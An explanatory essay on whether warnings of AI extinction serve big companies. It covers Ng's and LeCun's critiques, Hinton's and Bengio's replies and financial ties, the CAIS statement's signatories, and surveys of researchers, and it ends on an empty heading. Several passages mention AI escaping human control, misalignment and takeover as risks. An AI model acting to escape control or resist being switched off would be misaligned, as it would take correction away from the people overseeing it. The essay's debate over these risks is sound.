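# Hinton's and Bengio's reply to the regulatory capture objection: do independent researchers share the fear of AI extinction?

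## What objection were Hinton and Bengio answering?

The regulatory capture objection is the claim that talk of human extinction from artificial intelligence (AI) serves the large companies that build AI, because it leads to rules too burdensome for smaller or open-source rivals. Regulatory capture, an older term from the study of government, means that firms shape the rules that govern them to serve their own interests and hinder rivals. The objection spread in 2023, when some well-known AI researchers and executives began to warn the public that advanced AI poses an existential risk (x-risk), meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future.

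Much of the argument was between four computer scientists who, VentureBeat reported that autumn, were old friends. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, for their work on deep learning, the technique behind current AI systems. Hinton, who resigned from Google in May 2023, and Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, thought the risk was serious. LeCun, the chief AI scientist at Facebook's parent company Meta, thought it was overblown, and Andrew Ng agreed with him. Ng had co-founded the research team Google Brain and later served as chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu's AI group. In 2023 he taught at Stanford University and published a newsletter through DeepLearning.AI, an education company he had co-founded.

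### From alarm to a smaller market

The objection assumes that if famous scientists and executives keep saying AI could kill everyone, lawmakers will feel they have to act and will probably impose strict oversight, such as a licence to build powerful models, tests before release and liability for harm. Complying with these rules costs money. TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* pointed out in November 2023 that big companies have compliance departments for such work, while start-ups and open-source developers do not. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, told TheWrap that people who warn of doom might be "unintentionally aiding big tech firms".

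Open-source developers also cannot monitor how people use a model, or withdraw it, once they have released it for anyone to download, run and modify. A company that sells access through its own servers can do both. A rule that makes developers answer for later misuse is therefore an expense for the company, but open-source developers may be unable to comply with it.

The regulatory capture objection doesn't require anyone to lie, but much of the criticism in May 2023 was about salesmanship. On 30 May the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published the extinction statement, a single sentence that ranked the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The tech writer Alex Kantrowitz called the center's funding opaque and wondered whether the campaign was linked to executives' calls for regulation, according to the Los Angeles Times'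 *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (2023). The article also quoted a column from that March by Brian Merchant, who wrote that for someone in the position of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, "apocalyptic doomsaying about the terrifying power of AI serves your marketing strategy". The reasoning is that a product that could end the world must be powerful. An essay in Undark applied the same reasoning to scientists, who also like the public to think their work is important.

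This reading has some support. No executive of a major AI company signed the March 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause in AI development, but executives did sign the May statement, which asked for nothing so specific. The journalist Natasha Lomas emphasized the lack of a call for a pause in comments that appeared in Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023). The contrast is weak evidence about sincerity, since an executive who feared the technology and expected rivals to ignore a pause would have behaved the same way. The essay *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) did not address sincerity. It objected that the industry leaders who signed had proposed rules that would "further cement their power".

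### Ng's charge in October 2023

Ng put the charge most bluntly in an interview with the Australian Financial Review. Some large technology companies "would rather not have to try to compete with open source", said Ng, who named no company, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) quoted a further remark in which Ng called this "a weapon for lobbyists" who wanted laws that would damage the open-source community.

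Ng was objecting to licensing. In May, Altman had told a US Senate subcommittee that "regulatory intervention by governments" was crucial, a remark 80 Level quoted alongside Ng's reply, and had suggested an agency to license the most capable models. Ng, who had once taught Altman at Stanford, saw two bad ideas, the fear of extinction and the faith in burdensome licences. SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023) quotes him from the interview as saying that together they made a "massively, colossally dumb idea" that "would crush innovation". Elon Musk replied that the danger lay in supercomputer clusters costing billions, not in a start-up in a garage. If Musk was right, a rule could in principle cover the clusters and exempt the start-ups, and much of the later dispute is about whether real rules do.

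In a statement to the US Senate, Ng asked for rules on applications, such as rules to make medical devices safe and underwriting software fair, but called regulation of the underlying technology "ill-advised". The distinction matters for the objection because a rule on medical devices applies to whoever sells the device, while a rule on the technology applies to anyone who trains or publishes a model, including open-source developers. Ng's case also went beyond motives. In a 2023 letter in The Batch, the DeepLearning.AI newsletter, Ng described seeking out people who feared extinction and asking how it could happen, and predicted that such "sensationalist" claims would do serious harm.

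LeCun sided with Ng but did not accuse anyone of lying. He wrote that some technology leaders were "genuinely worried about existential risk" but wrong, and that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" companies that wanted to ban open research. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, called the belief in existential risk a "quasi-religious ideology", which implies that some people sincerely hold it, and said large companies were using it to promote their products.

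### Motive, origin and effect

These critics reached the same conclusion but disagreed about the facts behind it. It helps to separate three claims, because different evidence bears on each.

The **motive claim** is that people who voice the concern do so for gain and do not believe it. Warnings would count against this claim if they came from people with no commercial stake (no pay, shares, funding or other gain that depends on an AI company's fortunes), cost the speaker a job or a fortune, or dated from before the speaker had a company to protect. Such evidence applies only to the person who gave the warning, so it can clear a professor in Montreal without clearing a chief executive in San Francisco.

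The **origin claim** is that the companies invented the concern. This is false if people seriously raised the same concern before the companies existed. Even then, the companies may have amplified an old idea, as TheWrap alleged.

The **effect claim** is that talk of extinction helps large companies even when the people voicing it are sincere. Refuting it requires examining the rules that result from this talk, whom they bind, and what then happens to small developers. Neither the speakers' independence nor the age of the idea is evidence against it.

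In the interview, Ng mainly questioned motives, though the word "creating" also suggested where the fear came from. A year later, he shifted his emphasis. In The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, Ng listed incentives for alarm, including burdens on competitors, investor interest and free publicity. He also described how people who win praise for a mild warning grow more alarmist, then feel bound to stay consistent. This could happen to an academic as well as a chief executive, because it requires neither a commercial stake nor insincerity. But Ng granted that any particular person's motives "are hard to guess" and preferred to argue about a policy's effects, such as whether it would stifle open source. That is a better basis for argument because critics can check the text of a bill more readily than someone's motives.

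### Baptists and bootleggers

The effect claim has a respected precedent in economics. In his 1983 article *Bootleggers and Baptists*, the economist Bruce Yandle explained why industries so often fail to fight costly regulation. While reviewing proposed rules for the government in the 1970s, he had met industry representatives who feared that economists might succeed in getting rid of some of the rules. The title refers to laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobby for these laws and justify them publicly by the harm they think drinking does. Bootleggers also support them, because they profit when their legal competitors have to close for the day.

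In June 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen (2023) applied the idea to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World*, using Prohibition as the example instead of Sunday closing. He describes the Baptists of AI as true believers in existential risk: "strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it." The bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors", protected from competition by start-ups and open source. Andreessen argues that the bootleggers win, and cites as precedent the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking reform of 2010. Reformers wanted the act to fix the problem of banks that were "too big to fail", but it left those same banks much larger. He says this pattern holds "even when the Baptists are right", so the effect claim alone is no argument that the risk is small.

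The analogy is imperfect because Yandle's bootlegger gains from a closing law without having to obey it, whereas an AI company would have to comply with a licensing law. The company would gain an advantage only if the law burdened its rivals more. That depends on the law's thresholds, fees and exemptions, so a general theory cannot settle it.

Andreessen also went beyond the claim about effects. Later in the essay, he calls "AI safety experts" and "AI risk researchers" bootleggers too, because they are paid for their work. By that standard, no professional who studies a danger could count as independent. Andreessen had a stake too. Shin (2023), in Fortune, introduced the essay as the work of a billionaire venture capitalist who co-founded Andreessen Horowitz.

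### What the companies said and lobbied for

Up to December 2024, most leaders of large technology companies played down the risk of extinction from AI. Microsoft's Satya Nadella told WIRED in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of human-level AI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, answered "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea overhyped, and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips, compared AI to a microwave oven. Musk was the only sitting head of a technology giant to call AI an existential risk outright, though Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed the extinction statement. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all said publicly that AI could cause extinction, and critics mostly aim at these frontier AI companies, which build the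 most capable general models. Even at these companies, the tone changed as the money grew. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, but his September 2024 essay on the coming "Intelligence Age" did not mention extinction. Google, OpenAI and Meta also lobbied against SB 1047, a bill that would have put binding safety duties on developers of the largest models. California's legislature passed it, but the governor vetoed it. This record fits badly with the idea that large technology companies in general promote fear of extinction because it is good for business. It does not rule out that motive at every company, since a firm can fight a strict state bill and still welcome a federal licence, and a cynic can read Altman's change of tone as a sign that his warnings were a sales pitch he no longer needed.

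### The objection in 2025 and 2026

The objection has since moved from disputes among researchers into national politics, where its main target is Anthropic. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reported that on 14 October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House's AI and crypto czar, accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and of damaging start-ups by encouraging state laws. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the charge and that the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company.

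By 2026 the AI companies had much more money at stake, which gave more grounds for suspicion. In June, days after filing to go public, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development, and Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) recalled the old accusation of "doom marketing". In September Amodei and Altman both called for regulation and independent tests before release. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reported that analysts and former government evaluators thought Anthropic and OpenAI also wanted public favour and influence over their own safety terms. Not all the critics were rivals. Joe Lonsdale, who owns a share of Anthropic and would presumably profit from its dominance, warned of "an oligopoly that controls all of our policy", according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?*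 (2026).

Sacks answered that month that the companies should go ahead and slow down. According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, he objected to the conditions they attached: a waiver of antitrust law, which he said would let them "form a cartel", and an approval process that would displace ordinary product liability. That is a sharper test than anything from 2023, because a company is much easier to accuse of capture when it asks for a protected market in exchange for slowing down. Sacks also treats liability as the acceptable alternative, while other versions of the objection count it among the burdens that crush small developers.

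The writer Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, sorted the accusations into hype, distraction from present harms, and regulatory capture, and called all of them "clearly false". Alexander was arguing against the idea of a plot, but the claim about effects could be true without one. The companies also disagree about open models. In July 2026 Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, led by Huang, against restrictions on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Anthropic was the only frontier AI company that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), although Amodei denied ever having asked for a ban and called the less capable open models "a public good".

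Amodei argues that the rules adopted since 2023 spare small developers. Anthropic tries to design its proposals so that they hold back the frontier companies, itself included, and help smaller rivals, he wrote in August 2026, and many of the regulations it has backed exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or apply only to the most advanced models. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*, reported the exchange and sided mostly with Amodei. Kahn argued that big restaurant chains probably find food-safety rules easier to follow than small ones do, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants.

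Amodei has a stake in the matter, but California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, supports his description. It requires only frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a safety framework, so an ordinary start-up is exempt from that duty. The effect claim looks weak for that law. The claim is stronger against the federal power Amodei has requested, which would let the government block frontier models that fail independent safety tests. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* attacked that power as a restriction on open source. An exemption for less capable models would protect small developers only while they stayed behind the frontier. An open-weight developer that caught up, the competitor incumbents have most reason to fear, would need the government's permission to release its model.

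## What did Hinton and Bengio reply, and how independent were they?

Hinton replied to Ng in October 2023 with a single post about why he had left Google. Bengio had already answered a similar charge at greater length on his blog that June. Both men had some ties to the AI industry, so it matters what each had gained from it and when.

### Why Hinton left Google

On 1 May 2023 the New York Times reported that Hinton had resigned from Google and wanted to warn people about AI. According to CNN, he tweeted the same day that he had not left to criticize the company. In the tweet, which Startup Daily quoted, he wrote that he wanted to talk about the dangers "without considering how this impacts Google" and that Google had acted very responsibly.

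Hinton gave Lazarus (2023) a fuller explanation in *The godfather of AI*, a Spectator interview that week. He was 75 and found it harder to remember the fine details that technical work requires. He also wanted to praise Google, and thought his praise would be "much more credible if I'm not there". And he believed people who work for an organization inevitably censor themselves, even when nobody tells them what to say.

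Hinton's wish to praise Google doesn't fit well with the picture of him as a whistleblower. He told Lazarus that Google had been right to hold back its chatbots, and that OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft had forced Google to release them. This suggests some loyalty to a former employer, but he did not play down the danger of Google's products. He said he had begun to take extinction seriously after PaLM, a Google language model, explained why a joke was funny.

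Hinton has since given more weight to his age as a reason for leaving Google. In a July 2025 podcast interview, One Decision's *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop*, he said the media loved the story of an honest scientist who had to quit to speak out, but he called it "a myth". He said he left because he was 75 and could no longer program effectively, and that his wish to discuss the risks at a particular meeting affected only the exact date. The meeting was probably the EmTech Digital conference, where, according to MIT Sloan, he spoke two days after the Times article. His boss had offered to let him stay, do safety research and say what he liked, but Hinton declined because "you can't take their money and then not be influenced" by the company's interests.

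Hinton gave much the same account to Zhao (2025) in December 2025, in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*. He said he had always planned to retire at 75 and timed his exit so that he could speak freely to the Times. In an interview for the University of Edinburgh, he said he left "because I was old" and used the opportunity to warn about AI.

### The post to Ng

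Hinton replied to Ng in a post on 31 October 2023. He wrote that Ng was calling the idea of extinction from AI a big-tech conspiracy, and that "a datapoint that does not fit this conspiracy theory" was that he had left Google to speak freely about the existential threat. Business Insider reported the post as a direct answer to Ng's interview.

In the post, Hinton told the simplified story that he later called a myth. Giving up a career to deliver a warning is strong evidence of sincerity, but Hinton was 75 and already planned to retire, so he gave up much less. He gave up more by refusing Google's offer of paid safety work with freedom to speak, which he did not mention in the post. His conduct since then is also better evidence than the resignation. He has kept warning for more than three years without a Google salary, and told One Decision that he is now "responsible to nobody".

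Even a dramatic resignation would have answered only part of Ng's charge, since a retired scientist can be sincere while large companies exaggerate the same danger for gain. Hinton's resignation counts against the claim about motive in his own case, but it is little evidence about Sam Altman's motives.

Hinton has since argued that the companies are doing the opposite of what Ng alleged. He told One Decision that many people in big companies were playing down the risks in public, though he exempted Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who he thought wanted to do something about them. He added that technology companies said they favoured regulation but disliked any regulation they were shown. International Business Times' *A Pioneer In AI is Wondering Whether Humanity Might Be Better Off* (2026) reported in November that he thought leading AI executives understood the dangers but put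 profits first. Hinton spent a decade inside Google, and his account fits the lobbying against California's SB 1047. It fits less well with the calls for regulation that Anthropic and OpenAI made in September 2026.

### What Hinton stood to gain

Google hired Hinton in 2013 when it bought his company for $44 million, according to Fortune (2023). He had founded the company with two of his students. He then worked for Google half time for ten years. The money Google had already paid him did not depend on what happened to Google after he left, though it could have left him grateful. But any Google shares he kept would gain value if regulation protected Google from competitors, and lose value if it slowed Google down.

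Hinton also invested in Cohere, a start-up that builds language models. The University of Toronto's *AI startup Cohere raises US$40-million for natural language software* listed him among the backers of a 2021 funding round, and a notice from the university about the next round again described him as an investor. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, had been an intern in Hinton's lab at Google.

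If Hinton still held that stake in 2023, he had a commercial interest in the strict sense, but it is hard to say which way it would have biased him. Cohere was much smaller than Google or OpenAI, so the cost of a licence would have been a greater burden for it. DailyAI reported at the time of Britain's AI Safety Summit that Gomez had argued existential risk was not a productive subject for public policy, so Hinton was contradicting the head of a company he had invested in. But Cohere sold its models to businesses, and restrictions on free open models could have removed some of its competition.

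Reputation may matter more than money to someone of Hinton's age and standing. When One Decision asked whether he regretted being known as the godfather of AI, he said he quite liked it. He told Zhao that he now saw his mission as warning people about the risks. Someone with that mission would find it awkward to announce that the risks were small after all, and Ng later described this kind of commitment in his essay on the psychology of AI doom. But this pressure came after the warning. Before it, Hinton's reputation rested on neural networks, and he had good reason to keep believing they would do good. Lazarus also reported that Hinton had once left a job in the United States over government funding of AI, so 2023 was not the first time he had let such objections affect where he worked.

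### Bengio's answer to question 22

In June 2023, Bengio published *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, an imagined dialogue in which he answers someone who thinks there is no need to worry. In the last question, number 22, this skeptic points out that even GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, had many flaws, and asks whether the discussion of superhuman AI is just hype that serves "a clique of AI experts and a small group of companies".

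Most of his answer is about timing. He was not sure that superhuman AI was only a few years away, and hoped it would take decades. But given the recent pace of progress and his knowledge of current research, he saw a significant chance that researchers had already discovered most of what was needed to build it. He thought the missing part was mainly "system 2" ability, meaning slow, deliberate reasoning, and that someone might develop it within the next decade.

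Bengio cited a poll of AI researchers as support. One question was how likely it was that within ten years people would know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost a midsize company could afford. Respondents estimated the risk of catastrophe by multiplying that probability by the probability that someone would give the system a catastrophic goal or make it dangerously misaligned, and by the probability that society's defences would fail. The poll is weak evidence of what researchers in general believed, because it was informal and Bengio chose whom to consult.

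He addressed who was worried only after this, noting that over 100 professors had signed the extinction statement. He ended by warning that preventive policies should empower all humans and "not magnify an already unfair concentration of power", for example in the hands of a few companies.

This reply answers the charge that the fear is hype better than the charge that it serves companies. If the danger might be only years away, it is worth discussing whoever profits, and since professors share the concern, it is unlikely to be confined to people with companies to promote. But the warning at the end accepts that the wrong policies could give a few companies more power, which comes close to granting that the fear serves them. Bengio did not write that he or the professors had no commercial stake, though others have argued this for him. DailyAI, for example, described him and Hinton as "mainly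 unaffiliated". Being a professor does not rule out a commercial stake, since professors can found companies, advise them and own their shares.

### A change of mind

In August 2023 Bengio explained how he had come to his view in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He had read a draft of *Human Compatible*, computer scientist Stuart Russell's 2019 book about losing control of AI, and had understood its argument but not let it affect his work. He still thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away, and felt good about his research while "somehow looking the other way". One of his master's students, David Krueger, had worried about the problem for years. Bengio admitted that he had not paid much attention in an autumn 2023 podcast interview, Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are "Playing Dice with Humanity's Future"*.

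When ChatGPT came out in late 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures. Within a month or two it had impressed him, and GPT-4 seemed to reason even better, probably without any fundamental change in design. He shortened his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years. He wrote that the hard part was what this implied about his career. Most researchers want to see themselves as doing good, and it is "painful to face the idea" that their work may contribute to something very destructive. He thought this pain led people to dismiss the danger or look for reassuring arguments.

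The essay is useful evidence on motives because it describes an interest that ran against Bengio's conclusion. For decades his self-image had depended on AI being beneficial. But the essay is his own account of his thinking, and a convert may tell such a story partly because it makes the conversion more persuasive. Bengio acknowledged that cognitive biases were probably still affecting his thinking, and asked people with strong positions on both sides, himself included, to look for self-serving biases.

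### Bengio's money and institutions

Bengio has taught at the University of Montreal since 1993, and much of his funding has been public. The biography attached to *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), which he gave to a US Senate subcommittee that July, lists two successive Canadian research chairs and a 2016 grant of C$94 million, the largest in the university's history. Mila, the AI institute he founded in Montreal, is one of three centres the Canadian government funds.

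Bengio has had commercial ties too. In 2016 he co-founded Element AI, a Montreal company that sold AI software to businesses. The American software firm ServiceNow bought it in 2020 and made him an adviser. Mila also has corporate partners, which have included Google, Microsoft and Samsung. These ties would mostly have biased him towards optimism. A company that sells AI to cautious businesses gains nothing when its co-founder says the technology may escape human control, and an institute with corporate partners has reason to stay friendly with them. A suspicious reader could reply that friendliness towards Google and Microsoft would make a scientist favour rules that suit them, so the test is what rules he proposed.

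Bengio's interest in research funding, by contrast, gives him a reason to raise alarm. In his Senate testimony he asked for investment in AI safety on the scale of the space programme, and some of that money would presumably go to researchers like him. Andreessen treats paid safety experts as bootleggers, and by that standard this interest would disqualify Bengio. But it does not favour the frontier AI companies, since Bengio wanted much of the money to go to independent public laboratories.

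Philanthropy has added to that interest since June 2025, when Bengio launched LawZero with about $30 million in donations. The nonprofit aims to build safe AI systems without goals of their own. Its donors included Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, which had organized the March 2023 pause letter. Several of them give money specifically to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, so LawZero would probably struggle to raise funds if Bengio decided that the risks were small. LawZero also has an indirect commercial link to Anthropic, in which Tallinn, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Open Philanthropy's main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, all invested in 2021.

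LawZero's funding cannot explain what Bengio wrote two years earlier. The FAQ already described an AI "oracle" that would answer questions but have no goals or autonomy, so he held the idea before he had donors for it. Because he now has donors, his current statements deserve a little more caution than those of 2023.

### "Inadvertently helping"

In his answer to Hinton on 31 October, LeCun said that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" the opponents of open research, but he did not question their sincerity. Two days earlier, in a reply to the physicist Max Tegmark, he had divided the roles more sharply. He said Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were attempting regulatory capture, while Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were "giving ammunition" to the lobbyists. These two groups fit the story of the Baptists and bootleggers.

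LeCun had sometimes brought the two groups' motives into the argument. He praised Meta, his employer, as at least one big technology company that was "not lying about AI existential risk", which implied that others were. According to VentureBeat, he then backed away from this and instead accused some technology leaders of a superiority complex, saying they thought it was fine for them to build such systems but not for the general public.

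Once LeCun shifted his argument from motives to effects, Hinton's datapoint no longer helped. A lobbyist can quote a scientist in favour of a bad law even if the scientist has left Google, refused its money and means every word. LeCun could also point to Hinton's policy views. On the same day as his reply to Ng, Hinton sarcastically proposed that people open-source nuclear weapons too, to make them safer. LeCun had a larger commercial stake than either man, because he worked for a company that had built its AI strategy on open models, but this doesn't make him wrong about effects. He also made a factual claim about his colleagues when he called Hinton, Bengio, Tegmark and Russell "singular-but-vocal exceptions" among academics, in a post copied to the forum thread *Regulate Us!*.

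Bengio's policy proposals address the claim about regulation's effect more directly than his answer to question 22 does. His July testimony called for licences and for limits on who could obtain the code and trained models of the most advanced systems, which is close to what Ng feared. But he also asked that a substantial fraction of the licensed organizations be required to spread the benefits, through public funding or public-good objectives, so that power would not be concentrated in "a few licensed corporations".

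He went further that December in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), for a US Senate forum. He proposed that developers of potentially catastrophic systems should have to prove them safe, as drug companies must, and that a regulator should be able to switch them off. The regulator, not a company's chief executive, would decide whether a powerful frontier model could be open-sourced. Systems trained with little computing power would face lighter controls. Governments would also fund several nonprofit frontier laboratories in different democracies, overseen by boards that included independent academics and civil society.

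A company that wanted a protected market would be unlikely to ask for publicly funded rivals and a regulator who could switch off its products. In his 2024 essay *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio directed the same suspicion at opponents of regulation, arguing that they often had a financial or personal interest in speed. He accepted that open models might be doing more good than harm for now. But he doubted that they would spread power as widely as their supporters hoped, because the costs of training the most advanced systems were rising so fast that very few organizations would be able to pay them.

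However, lawmakers can adopt the licences without the public laboratories. Bengio told Obsolete that he did not expect governments to take frontier AI out of private hands in the short term. He also said it was lucky that the leaders of many frontier companies were aware of the risks, and worried that less scrupulous newcomers would undercut them by skimping on safety. An incumbent seeking protection from start-ups could make the same argument. In his comparison with medicine, Bengio put safety at something like 97% of the cost of designing a drug. If AI safety cost anything near that share, a small developer could not afford a licence without public money or an exemption.

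## How many researchers without a commercial stake share the concern?

Hinton and Bengio are only two people. The motive claim could be wrong about them and still right about most other worried researchers if nearly all of those researchers worked for AI companies. Public statements show which other researchers were willing to sign, and surveys give some idea of how common the concern is.

### Who signed the extinction statement

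David Krueger, the former student whose worries Bengio had once mostly ignored, was teaching at Cambridge when he came up with the idea of a one-sentence statement, which more people could agree to than a long letter. The Center for AI Safety published it on 30 May 2023. Its signatories agreed that the world should make it "a global priority" to reduce the risk that AI causes human extinction, as it should with pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers on that scale. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), staff verified each signature by email or personal contact. These checks protected against forged names but did not establish whether signatories had financial interests.

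The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, as did executives from Microsoft and Google. Meta's leaders did not, according to the press release.

A day after publication, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (2023) carried about 375 names. The center labeled about 160 of them "AI Scientists" and nearly all the rest "Other Notable Figures", a group that included philosophers, physicists, a former president of Estonia and the musician Grimes. Many of the notable figures had nothing to gain from AI but also no special knowledge of it, so the AI scientists are the better group to count.

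About 100 of the AI scientists were listed with only a university or public research institute beside their names, 50 with only a company, six with both, and five with nonprofits. All but two of the 50 company scientists worked for Google, Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. The university group included Stuart Russell and Dawn Song of Berkeley, Bart Selman of Cornell, and Andrew Barto, an emeritus professor who helped found reinforcement learning, which trains machines by reward. The six with both included David Silver, of University College London and Google DeepMind, and Roger Grosse, of the University of Toronto and Anthropic.

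The printed affiliations omit some commercial ties. Hinton appeared only as an emeritus professor, with no mention of his investment in Cohere. Scott Aaronson appeared only as a professor at the University of Texas, although he was then on leave to work on safety at OpenAI. Among the notable figures, Jaan Tallinn appeared as a co-founder of Skype and Dustin Moskovitz as the head of the software company Asana, with no mention of either man's investment in Anthropic. The list therefore contains fewer than 100 university AI scientists without a commercial stake.

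By October 2024, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* listed about 310 AI scientists. About 160 were affiliated only with a university or public institute and 130 only with a company, so the company share had risen from under a third to more than two fifths. The new signatories included two Meta employees, one of them a director of marketing science, so the center used the label "AI Scientists" loosely.

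### What a signature commits someone to

A signatory accepts that the risk of extinction from AI is real and large enough to deserve a worldwide effort. The sentence contains no probability, date or policy. Someone who puts the chance at 1% could sign it, since even a 1% chance of losing everyone is worth a great deal of effort to remove, and an opponent of licensing could sign it too. The sentence also doesn't specify how AI would cause extinction, so it covers people who fear that terrorists will use AI to design a pathogen and people who fear that humans will lose control of AI.

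The organizers hoped the statement would bring existential risk "further into the overton window" (the range of opinions people can voice without seeming extreme), according to *Statement on AI Extinction*, the announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum. That was a reasonable aim, but the best way to achieve it is to collect as many prominent names as possible, which doesn't produce a fair sample of opinion.

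This limits the list's value as evidence against LeCun. In his October 2023 reply to Tegmark, reproduced in *Regulate Us!*, he wrote that "very few" of their academic colleagues believed in the doomsday scenarios. He named Tegmark, Hinton, Bengio and Russell as the exceptions and said the vast majority were "massively in favor of open AI R&D". If he meant that these four were nearly alone, he was wrong, because about 100 university AI scientists had signed the statement five months earlier. But 100 is still very few in a field where tens of thousands publish, and some signatories may not have believed in any particular doomsday scenario. Signatories may also have favoured open research, which the statement didn't mention.

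A missing signature doesn't show disagreement either. Some researchers rejected the statement, but others never saw it, dislike open letters, or didn't want to sign alongside Altman. Nobody can calculate from the list what percentage of researchers agree with the statement without knowing how many considered signing and declined.

When Obsolete asked Bengio that autumn how machine learning researchers now saw existential risk, he said that about 0.1% of people used to pay attention to the question and "maybe now it's 5%", and laughed. He added that a majority still felt uncomfortable with it. His figures were an offhand guess at how many people paid attention, not how many would call the risk serious if asked. Still, he and LeCun both thought that active concern was unusual among their colleagues in 2023.

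### What researchers answer in surveys

The largest survey gives a different impression. In late 2023, AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, contacted researchers who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports that 2,778 people took part, about 15% of those contacted. The main question on extinction asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This is broader than extinction alone and close to the usual meaning of existential risk.

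The 1,321 people who answered that question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. Kauk (2026) noted in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that answers ranged from 0% to 100%. Depending on the wording, 38% to 51% of survey respondents put the chance of such an outcome at 10% or more.

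LeCun was right that few researchers believe in doomsday if he meant that few expect it to happen, since the typical respondent gave it a 5% chance. But few engineers would call a bridge safe if they thought it had a 5% chance of collapsing, so if he meant that few researchers take the possibility seriously, he was wrong about the people who answered.

A response rate of 15% could bias the results considerably, because people who worry about AI may be keener to fill in a questionnaire about its future. But even if every researcher who ignored the invitation would have put the risk at zero, about 6% of everyone contacted would still have put it at 10% or more, using the low figure of 38%. That is more than 1,000 people, far more than LeCun's four exceptions, and the percentage is coincidentally close to Bengio's 5%. The true share is probably higher, since at least some of the people who ignored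 the email were presumably worried.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported critics' objections and linked the subject to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and increasingly treats AI as a threat to humanity's existence. The critics said that a preoccupation with speculative futures drew attention away from discrimination, privacy and labour rights. This argument about priorities could be correct even if the survey measured opinion perfectly. Grace replied to doubts about the survey's method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, writing that misunderstandings had led people to underestimate its robustness. She and her colleagues had also told invited researchers little about the survey's content before they chose to take part, which should have reduced the tendency of worried people to volunteer.

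An event at Harvard shows how much self-selection can matter. Before a public discussion of existential risk, the organizers put an adapted version of the AI Impacts question to people who had chosen to attend. The mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean, and the median was in the 40–60% range. Other differences may also have contributed to the gap: the audience were not mainly AI researchers, the wording differed slightly, and AI had advanced a good deal in the two years between the surveys. Still, a poll of people who attend talks on extinction is weak evidence of what a profession thinks, whereas AI Impacts at least began with a list of publications.

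*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a smaller survey of 111 AI experts, looked for the cause of the disagreement. It found that 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but many had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety. Those who knew least were also the least worried. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or it may be that people who already worry are the ones who read about AI safety, while skeptics see no reason to spend time on it. Bengio's story only partly supports the first explanation, since reading Russell's book was not enough to change his work.

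The most recent evidence is a survey that Sandle (2026) reported in November in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*. More than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. That is a stronger position than agreeing that preventing extinction should be a priority, and it is an odd one for anyone whose income depends on a frontier AI company. University researchers have less to lose from a slowdown, because few universities can afford to train frontier models.

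### Do company researchers worry more?

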